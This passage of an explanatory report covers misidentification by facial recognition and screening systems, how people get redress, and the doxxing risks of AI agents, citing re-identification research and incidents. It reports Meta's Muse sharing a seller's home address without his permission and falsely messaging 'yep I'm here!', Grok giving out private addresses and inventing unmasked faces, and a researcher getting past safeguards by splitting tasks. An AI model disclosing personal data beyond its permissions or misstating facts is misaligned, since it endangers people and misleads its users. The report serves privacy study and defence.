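The police recorded no false alerts at any of the four, although they couldn't confirm one of the Hammersmith matches. In Ilford alone, the program made the equivalent of about 308 million comparisons between a passer-by and a person on the watchlist. An error rate of one in 10,000, the NIST limit for a single comparison, would have produced about 30,800 false alerts there. A strict threshold can prevent most false matches, but the record doesn't show how many wanted people walked past without an alert.

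Officers took no action after 14 of the 33 alerts, which shows that they didn't treat a match as enough for an arrest. They can also speak to the person and check identification on the spot, so a mistake may last minutes instead of months.

The Metropolitan Police argue that live facial recognition makes London safer. It led to 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025, and more than a quarter of these were of people involved in violence against women and girls, according to the force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). Over about the same period, the cameras scanned more than three million faces and gave 10 false alerts, none of which led to an arrest, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. Even if the 962 arrests were the only correct alerts, about 99% of all alerts would have been correct.

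Supporters of live facial recognition on the London Assembly, the city's elected scrutiny body, said it had led to more than 2,100 arrests by July 2026. Their motion, *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), also welcomed a High Court ruling that the police force's policy on the technology complies with human rights law.

The British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces at some of London's busiest train stations and got one false alert and no correct ones, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) by Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology. That rate of false alerts is close to the Metropolitan Police's rate of about one in 300,000, though a single false alert is too few to measure a rate well. The large difference between the two forces was in correct alerts, which depend on how many wanted people walk past.

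Eight of the Metropolitan Police's 10 false alerts involved black people. The force said the sample was very small and the imbalance wasn't statistically significant. Whether it was significant depends on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were black. Chance alone would give eight or more out of 10 about 5% of the time if half of them were, but only about 0.2% of the time if 30% were. The makeup of the watchlist matters too, because a program is more likely to confuse people who look alike.

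Critics also object to scanning millions of people who aren't suspected of anything, and would still object if the cameras never made a mistake. Garbett (2026), in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, called on the police to stop using the technology immediately and argued that the force can't prove its claim about public safety without publishing the full cost of deployments.

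### How the errors got past the checks

In several of these cases, somebody treated a lead as proof. TransUnion called its alerts potential matches, but the dealer still turned Ramirez away, and Clearview called Lipps a potential match, but the detectives still sought a warrant. It would help to have a rule about what the next person must do before acting, such as getting a birth date or evidence of where the suspect was. A more cautious label probably wouldn't have changed what the dealer or the detectives did.

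Checks also failed because they used the same evidence as the original match. A useful check would distinguish the right person from a namesake or a lookalike, which the detectives' comparison would not have done.

Copying makes both problems worse. As with copied web pages, an official who found Ibrahim's listing in two databases could have mistaken the copy for independent confirmation. AI agents can also spread errors by copying. If the landlord's agent writes "eviction in 2016" in its notes on Ortiz, another agent may later repeat the claim in a report without including the court record or mentioning that the match was uncertain. Each copy should therefore include the match probability and a link to the original source.

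### What redress needs

Redress is how a misidentified person gets an error found, corrected and made good. It starts with notice, which people on US watchlists mostly don't get. The government generally won't confirm or deny that somebody is listed, because a real suspect who found out could destroy evidence or avoid detection. A landlord seldom has a comparable reason for secrecy. The agent's notice to Ortiz should explain what the record contains, where it came from, how he can dispute it and when the landlord will decide.

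The company also needs to keep the evidence behind each match. Ibrahim's lawyers could show what had gone wrong because the agent's form still existed. For an AI agent, the action gate's evidence record can serve the same purpose if it also includes the search results and the name of anyone who approved the action. Without these, a reviewer can only repeat the search, which may by then give a different result.

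A correction has to reach everyone who received the error. If the screening company sent Ortiz's report to 20 landlords, correcting its own file won't help him with any of them. The company should keep a list of recipients, send each of them the correction and ask them to confirm that they have updated their copies, including any notes their agents made.

Even then, the same mistake can return, because the next search will find the same namesake. To prevent this, TSA adds misidentified travelers to a Cleared List, and US Customs and Border Protection, which screens people at the border, creates an override record so that its officers don't stop them again. The redress program may also give travelers a seven-digit number to enter when they book a flight, according to GAO. This works, but the misidentified traveler has to remember the number each time.

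An AI agent's marker should apply to one person and one record, such as "this court record does not belong to this applicant". If the agent used a marker to ignore all eviction records under the name Daniel Ortiz, it could miss one that does belong to the applicant, and could also clear other men with that name. The marker should include the evidence for the decision, so somebody can reopen the case if new information appears.

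Redress also has to be fast enough to help. During the period GAO studied, nine people used the government's second-stage process to ask why they were on the No Fly list, and eight of their cases were still open when the period ended. Lipps spent 108 days in jail before she could appear in the court handling her case. An apartment may be gone within a week, so the landlord should hold it while Ortiz disputes the record. If the correction comes after the apartment is gone, it can still clear his name, but the company should compensate him for the loss.

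## Exposing people: the doxxing risk when agents look people up

Doxxing is revealing a person's identity, address or other private details without consent, in a way that exposes them to harm. An agent can do this even when it has identified the person correctly. Redress then helps much less than it does after a mistaken identification, because there is no false match to correct and nobody can make a stranger forget an address. Before disclosing private details, an agent therefore needs a good purpose and permission, as well as certainty about who the person is.

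In September 2026, Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Muse, Meta's new AI agent, handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Muse accepted a buyer's offer, sent him Robb's home address and arranged a pickup without Robb's knowledge, as Sataua reported in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (2026). The buyer came with his wife and daughter and messaged that he had arrived. Muse replied "yep I'm here!" from Robb's account, although Robb wasn't at home, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026). The family left after 20 minutes.

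Muse had the right seller, buyer and address, so no identity check would have stopped it from sharing the address. The dispute is about whether it had permission to do so. Robb had entered the address as the pickup location but says he never allowed Muse to give it to buyers. Sood wrote in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (2026) that it was unclear whether Muse had gone beyond its permissions. According to IT之家's *Meta AI智能体Muse被指未经许可泄露用户住址，擅自约买家上门交易* (2026), Meta's David Singleton said Muse had followed users' direct instructions in similar complaints the company had looked into.

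Both sides could be sincere, because a "pickup location" could be an address to give any buyer who asks, or one to give only a buyer whose offer Robb has accepted himself. Muse could have found out which he meant by asking Robb whether to send his home address to this buyer for a pickup that night.

### When no match probability is high enough

The earlier formula for the identity threshold assumed that acting on the right person does only good. For a disclosure, let $D$ be the harm it does to the right person. With the same benefit $B$, harm to a stranger $H$ and match probability $p$ as before, disclosure is worth

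$$p(B - D) - (1-p)H$$

on average. If $B$ is larger than $D$, this is above zero when

$$p > \frac{H}{H + B - D}.$$

If $D$ is at least as large as $B$, the disclosure does no good on balance even at 100%.

For example, if $H$ is 20 and $B$ is 10, the threshold is 67% when the disclosure does the right person no harm, 80% when $D$ is 5 and 95% when $D$ is 9. Once $D$ reaches 10, no amount of evidence about identity is enough.

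The agent seldom knows $D$, because $D$ depends on who is asking. Suppose 1,000 people ask for somebody's home address. 990 of them want to send a card or return a lost wallet, and would each gain 1 unit of benefit. The other 10 are stalkers who would each do 500 units of harm. Giving all of them the right address would do 990 units of good and 5,000 of harm, even though 99% of the requesters mean well.

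Before looking anyone up, the agent should therefore find out what the requester is trying to do and whether they could do it with less information. It should also check that the person has agreed to this disclosure to this recipient, or that the requester has a legal right to the information. Ortiz's consent to a background check by one landlord doesn't permit the agent to give his birth date to the other tenants or his new address to a former partner.

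An agent usually can't verify why someone wants to look a person up. A stalker can claim to be a cousin, so it is safer for the agent to offer help that would do little harm even if the requester were lying.

### What it costs to name a pseudonymous user

Many people write about their health, work or politics under a pseudonym. Re-identification, which means finding the real person behind a pseudonym or an anonymized record, used to take a skilled investigator hours. In February 2026, Lermen and colleagues reported that AI agents with web access could do it in minutes, for $1 to $4 a profile.

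Their main test of these agents used 338 members of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers from each profile before giving it to the agent. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for about 86. In a larger test, a program tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users. The table shows the precision figures from that test as numbers of people.

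| Test | People searched for | Right matches | Wrong matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent searching the web, Hacker News users | 338 | 226 | 25 |
| Agent searching the web, interviewed scientists | 33 | 9 | 2 |
| Matching program at 90% precision | 987 | about 535 | about 59 |
| Matching program at 99% precision | 987 | about 445 | about 4 or 5 |

At 99% precision, the program found 45% of the people, compared with 0.1% for an older method that used no language model. Lowering the required precision to 90% finds about 90 more people but also links about 55 more to a stranger's posts. If the web-searching agent did as well on 10,000 profiles, it would name about 6,700 people correctly and attribute somebody else's writing to about 740. The searches would cost $10,000 to $40,000.

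An agent can do harm whether or not it identifies the right person. A correct match could reveal a whistleblower to an employer, and a wrong one could get an employee fired for a colleague's posts. Stricter matching protects the misidentified employee, but not the whistleblower.

People who link to their own LinkedIn pages aren't trying to hide, so Lermen and colleagues accept that their tests may overstate how many users an agent can find. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to other users, but precision may still be lower. If the web-searching agent made the same 25 wrong guesses in a more careful group of 338 people and correctly named only 10% of them, or 34 people, only 58% of its answers would be right.

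Lermen and colleagues also estimate that one of their programs could find at least 9% of the people who have a match, at 90% precision, even if only one search in 10,000 has a match to find. By the precision formula given earlier, the program would have to name somebody in no more than about one in a million searches for people who have no match. The estimate could be correct, but the test included only about 5,000 such searches, far too few to establish it. Even an error-free result would rule out only error rates above about 0.06%, and at a rate of 0.06%, fewer than 2% of the program's answers would be right.

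The more somebody writes, the easier they are to find. In a test that split Reddit users' film discussions into two sets, the program found 3% of the users who had mentioned one film in both sets and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more, at 90% precision.

### Profiles for 59 cents

An agent can also expose people without naming them. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, built AutoProfiler, a set of agents that reads a person's public posts and lists the personal details they reveal. In a test on Twitter accounts, a profile took about 30 seconds and cost $0.59, while a human would need roughly an hour and cost about 50 times as much.

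AutoProfiler listed an average of 86 details per user for 250 very active Reddit accounts. More than half were sensitive but not very identifying, such as family troubles or health problems. Fewer than 5% of the users had revealed an explicit identifier. Users who wrote about sensitive matters tended to reveal less identifying information, which suggests that many people take some care.

That care may not be enough. Du and colleagues took the ten Reddit users with the most identifying profiles and searched LinkedIn for people who matched their details. Each search found fewer than five people, and one found a single person, who matched on location, occupation, education and gender. However, nobody confirmed that this person was the Reddit user, who may not be on LinkedIn.

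With GPT-5, the system's profiles were enough to name 95% of a group of verified Twitter users. These were public figures, and the model that guessed the names could use information about them from its training data. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the system could identify a private person who appears in no model's training data.

### Linking people without being asked

An agent may name someone even when the user isn't trying to identify anybody. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a benchmark called InferLink. Each case has two small tables, one anonymous and one that identifies people by name or customer number. Exactly one person appears in both. In one case, the user asks whether customers who write product reviews also spend more. The agent can answer without saying who wrote the anonymous reviews.

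The researchers also ran the same cases with a request to find anyone who appears in both tables, and with a request to find one particular person. The table gives the percentage of 60 cases in which each model identified the person.

| Request | Claude 4.5 | o4-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary analysis | 77 | 40 | 13 |
| Find anyone in both tables | 92 | 48 | 85 |
| Find a particular person | 98 | 72 | 85 |
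| Ordinary analysis, with a privacy instruction | 7 | 5 | 0 |

A privacy instruction nearly stopped the agents from identifying people without being asked, but it also lowered the share of analyses they completed by 5 to 10 percentage points. When the user asked the agent to identify a particular person, the instruction cut Claude 4.5's completion rate from 99% to 45%. Whether that drop is bad depends on the task. A company investigating fake reviews may have a good reason to identify the customer, but a seller who wants to punish a critic doesn't.

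Each table held only ten people, with no near-duplicates, so the benchmark can't measure how often agents would link the wrong person. The three models are also older than the ones most people use now. Even so, a developer's rule that applies only when somebody asks for a name would have missed every case in the first row.

Ko and colleagues also gave an agent 40 anonymized search histories that the internet company AOL had released in 2006, and could confirm the agent's answer for 10 of them. Attaching a name to a history links that person to every search in it, including any about an illness, a debt or a divorce. The researchers counted only confirmed successes, so the ratio of wrong names to right ones is unknown.

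### The wrong Steve Groves

On January 7, 2026, a masked agent of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. Users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to remove the agent's mask from images of the shooting. Grok produced pictures of a face, which spread with the name Steve Grove, according to NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent*. It wasn't clear where the name came from.

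At least two men with that name had nothing to do with the shooting. Steven Grove, who owns a gun shop in Springfield, Missouri, woke to find his Facebook page under attack. Meta removed his personal account and quickly rejected his appeal, Tuquero reported in *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* (2026). Grove told Tuquero that he had never been to Minnesota. The other man, Steve Grove, is the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*. The newspaper said it was monitoring what it believed was a coordinated disinformation campaign.

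Hany Farid, an expert on digital images at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that AI enhancement tends to invent facial details, so the result can look sharp and still be useless for identifying anyone. In the matching model, a resemblance between a real man and an invented part of a face multiplies the odds by 1, because the invented part is no more likely to resemble the masked agent than anyone else. According to Tuquero, the gun-shop owner did look like the man in the pictures, which may have made the false name more convincing even though the resemblance wasn't evidence.

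News organizations later identified the federal agent as a different man, partly from court records about an earlier incident in which a driver dragged him with a car. The Department of Homeland Security refused to name him. People can reasonably disagree about whether the public should know the name of an official who kills somebody. But a correct answer from Grok would also have reached the angry crowd that went after the two Groves, without an editor first deciding what to leave out.

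### Chatbots that give out home addresses

Grok has also given out the addresses of private people. In late 2025, Dupré's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* described a test in which reporters entered the names of 33 people who weren't public figures, often adding little more than the word "address".

Ten of Grok's answers gave the person's current home address, seven gave an old one, and another four gave a correct work address. In a dozen cases, Grok returned addresses and other details for people other than the one the reporters meant, often as a list of people with similar names. It refused outright only once. It also frequently provided phone numbers, email addresses, and relatives' names and addresses unprompted. Grok's developer, xAI, didn't respond to the reporters' questions.

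The wrong answers are dangerous too. A stalker who followed one of the seven old addresses could have gone to the home of whoever lives there now. Including the 12 answers about other people, 19 answers pointed to a stranger's home or details, while 10 gave the right current home. Making Grok more accurate would protect these strangers but put the people it was asked about in more danger.

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all declined similar requests in the same test. *Dear Chatbots* (Sherman, 2026), an article for the privacy group EPIC, found that these three and Meta AI also refused when asked for "someone's home address". Sherman then asked Gemini and ChatGPT where else to look. Gemini named several people-search sites, which collect public records and sell them cheaply. ChatGPT described such sites in general terms and named ten after one more question. The first question didn't name anybody,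 so it tested how the chatbots talk about addresses more than whether they would look one up.

Chatbots also haven't always refused to give out personal information. In May 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that chatbots had given out people's real phone numbers. The article covered work by doctoral student Yael Eiger and colleagues, who study how people can use chatbots to find personal information, according to the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (2026). Google said it was looking into the cases and pointed to a page where people can object to its use of their data or ask for corrections. A reporter then got ChatGPT to produce the reporter's own address and phone number, though both were out of date, according to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (2026).

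### Why more certainty can mean more exposure

Requiring an agent to be very sure of a person's identity protects people from false matches, but the agent usually reaches that certainty by collecting more personal data. If the landlord's agent compares birth dates in every court record under the name Daniel Ortiz to avoid a mistake about one applicant, it reads about 50 strangers' cases.

It is usually better for an agent to get one strong identifier, from a source that already holds it, than to collect many details of someone's life. With the invented figures used earlier, a matching full birth date multiplies the odds by about 17,700 and a matching city by 8. Without the birth date, the agent would need five independent details as strong as the city to get the same effect, perhaps Ortiz's employer, school, church, gym and car. The landlord would then know much more about him but be no surer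 that the court record was his. Adding details can also make matching worse, as the tests on company records showed.

If the purpose or permission test fails, the agent has no reason to collect identifying details. If it searches before asking about permission, it will already have built a profile it may not be allowed to share.

An agent can often avoid the problem by choosing an action with a lower threshold. Suppose a woman asks an agent to find her half-brother, whom she has never met. Giving her his home address could harm him even if the agent has the right man. If the agent sends him her letter instead, he can decide whether to reply, and a stranger who gets it by mistake is only briefly confused. With a benefit of 10 for reaching the brother and a harm of 0.5 for bothering a stranger, the threshold for sending the letter is about 5%, so the agent can stop searching much earlier.

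### Finding somebody without exposing them

Passing on a message works for many requests, but it can still expose people. The woman's letter should leave out family illnesses and other private matters until the man confirms who he is, because he may be a different man with the same name. The agent should also give her the same reply whether or not it has found anybody, such as "If we can reach him, we will forward your letter." Otherwise, a violent former husband could use the service to learn that his ex-wife is alive and reachable.

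A requester looking for an old friend can often name a school, a former street or a mutual acquaintance, so the agent doesn't have to search the web for those details. The agent can also ask why the requester wants to find the person. Someone who wants to return a wallet, for example, needs only a way to get it to its owner, and if the agent provides one, they have less reason to look for the owner's address elsewhere.

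The agent can also ask the person directly. Robb could have approved or refused the pickup in a few seconds. When the person isn't the user, the agent should use contact details that the person has published or given for this kind of use, and should reveal only as much about the requester as the person needs to decide.

Sometimes the agent only has to check a detail. The landlord could send Ortiz's birth date to the court and get back a yes or no, much like the street check for retail accounts. If the answer is no, the landlord doesn't learn the other man's birth date.

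Such a service has to limit guesses, because a program with unlimited tries would quickly find a person's birth year or full birth date. With three tries and 50 possible years, a guesser has a 6% chance of finding the birth year but only about a 1 in 6,000 chance of finding the full date. The service should count guesses per record as well as per account, because an attacker can open many accounts.

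When the search is over, the agent shouldn't keep a dossier. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told Sataua that users can withdraw an agent's access to an account but can't take back the data it has already seen. OpenAI lets users of its always-on agents, called dots, ask it to delete personal information.

Deleting everything would destroy the evidence people need to seek redress. A company can protect privacy and keep this evidence by recording that "the full birth date matched the court file", with a link to the file, instead of copying the date. It can limit who sees that record and delete it when the time for disputes has passed. It should delete details about candidates the agent ruled out sooner than that, unless one of them needs a marker to prevent the same mistake.

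Developers can build the most important limit into the tool. An agent can check whether two records match without having permission to send either one to anybody. If the search tool returns only the requested detail, the model can't disclose extra details such as the names of somebody's children.

### What privacy law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organizations to keep personal data accurate and to collect only what is necessary for a stated purpose. They also need a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest that the person's own interests don't outweigh. These duties apply even to data that anyone can find online.

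How much personal data a company should collect depends on its purpose, even when accuracy seems to call for more and minimization for less. Collecting a birth date is easy to defend if the company needs it to avoid attaching a stranger's court record to Ortiz, but keeping a list of his relatives in case it becomes useful is harder to defend. A company that gets someone's data from a source other than that person must tell them within a month, with some exceptions.

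The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activities. The woman looking for her half-brother is probably exempt, but the company that runs her agent may not be. The GDPR also lets people ask a company to correct or delete their data, or object to its use, but these rights help only people who know the company has data about them.

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so how well an address is protected depends on where it came from and whose it is. The Driver's Privacy Protection Act of 1994 restricts what state motor vehicle departments can release. A 2022 law, named after a judge's son, Daniel Anderl, whom a gunman killed at the family's home in 2020, lets federal judges have their home addresses taken offline. Most states run address confidentiality programs, which give survivors of abuse a substitute mailing address. An agent that finds a substitute address should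 use it and stop looking for the real one.

California's Delete Act lets residents send one deletion request to every registered data broker, and brokers had to start acting on these requests in August 2026. In most of the country, people-search sites can still sell addresses legally. Dupré says they operate in a legal gray area but generally don't break federal privacy law.

Several states also have laws against doxxing itself. Illinois, for example, has let victims sue since 2024. These laws usually depend on what the person who published the details intended or knew about the likely harm, so they are a poor fit for an agent that gives an address to a polite stranger in a private chat. The stranger may intend harm but has published nothing, and the company that runs the agent may know nothing about either person.

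### What AI companies' own rules cover

AI companies forbid some of this in their terms for users. xAI's terms prohibit "violating a person's privacy", according to Dupré, but the technical document for its model didn't specifically list requests for personal information among the harmful requests. OpenAI's 2025 usage policies forbid compiling or distributing people's private information without their authorization. Anthropic's 2025 policy forbids collecting private contact details without permission.

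Rules like these let a company close the accounts of users it catches, but they don't determine what the model will do when a new user types a name, as Grok's answers showed. To show that its rules work, a company could publish how often its agents reveal a private person's address in a standard test, with separate figures for current addresses, old addresses and addresses that belong to a namesake.

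### Legitimate searches

An agent that refused every question about a person would fail many users who have good reasons to ask. An agent can often help these users without giving out an address.

| Purpose | What the requester needs | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a lost relative | A way to get in touch | Forward a letter |
| Checking an online seller for fraud | Whether the seller's details are genuine | Check the details the seller supplied, and answer yes or no |
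| Screening a tenant | Whether a record is the applicant's | Show the applicant the record first |
| Delivering court papers | Delivery to the right person | Refer the requester to a licensed process server |
| Reporting on an official | The official's name and conduct | Find public records and cite them, but leave out home and family |

Journalism is the hardest of these cases. A reporter sometimes has to identify somebody who doesn't want to be found, and asking permission may prompt the subject to destroy evidence. The purpose test can justify a search that the permission test alone would forbid. It still limits what the agent collects, because readers can judge an official's conduct without knowing where the official's children go to school. The reporter also has to confirm the name independently, as news organizations did in Minneapolis.

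People-search sites reveal more about a person than phone books did, and they make that person easier to find. Somebody using a phone book had to know which city to look in, and the book didn't list a person's workplace, relatives and previous homes beside their name. Sherman similarly notes that somebody who wanted a paper public record had to know roughly where a person lived and go to a government office there, while a people-search site needs little more than a name. Some people still think the concern about addresses is overblown. As Gizmodo points out, every American city used to distribute a book of residents' addresses and phone numbers, and people considered that normal. The comparison is fair for a single address.

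### Why researchers doubt that refusals will stop misuse

Refusing direct requests for a private person's address stops people who act on impulse or don't know where else to look, and honest users lose little if the agent offers to forward a message. In the test with 33 scientists, Lermen and colleagues got no name for 22, because the model either refused or couldn't decide. They don't say how many were refusals.

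They are still pessimistic about blocking determined users. Re-identification consists largely of summarizing, searching and ranking, which agents also do for students and recruiters. A model that sees only one of these steps may have no sign of what the user intends. An earlier researcher had already got past safeguards by splitting the work into harmless-looking tasks.

A company's refusals also don't affect people who run a model on their own computers. In Du and colleagues' test on public figures, profiles made with Llama-3, which anyone can download, led to the right name 86% of the time, compared with 92% for GPT-4. InferLink also shows that an agent may identify somebody even when there is no suspicious request to refuse.

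Other measures limit the data available. Lermen and colleagues suggest that websites cap how much user data a program can fetch, detect automated copying and restrict bulk downloads. Du and colleagues propose giving users more control over who can see their past posts. Sherman puts much of the blame on data brokers, and doubts that AI companies will support limits on copying public records, because their business depends on collecting public data. Restrictions at the source would make misuse harder even for someone with a private model, who still needs posts and records to search. But they can't remove copies people have already made.
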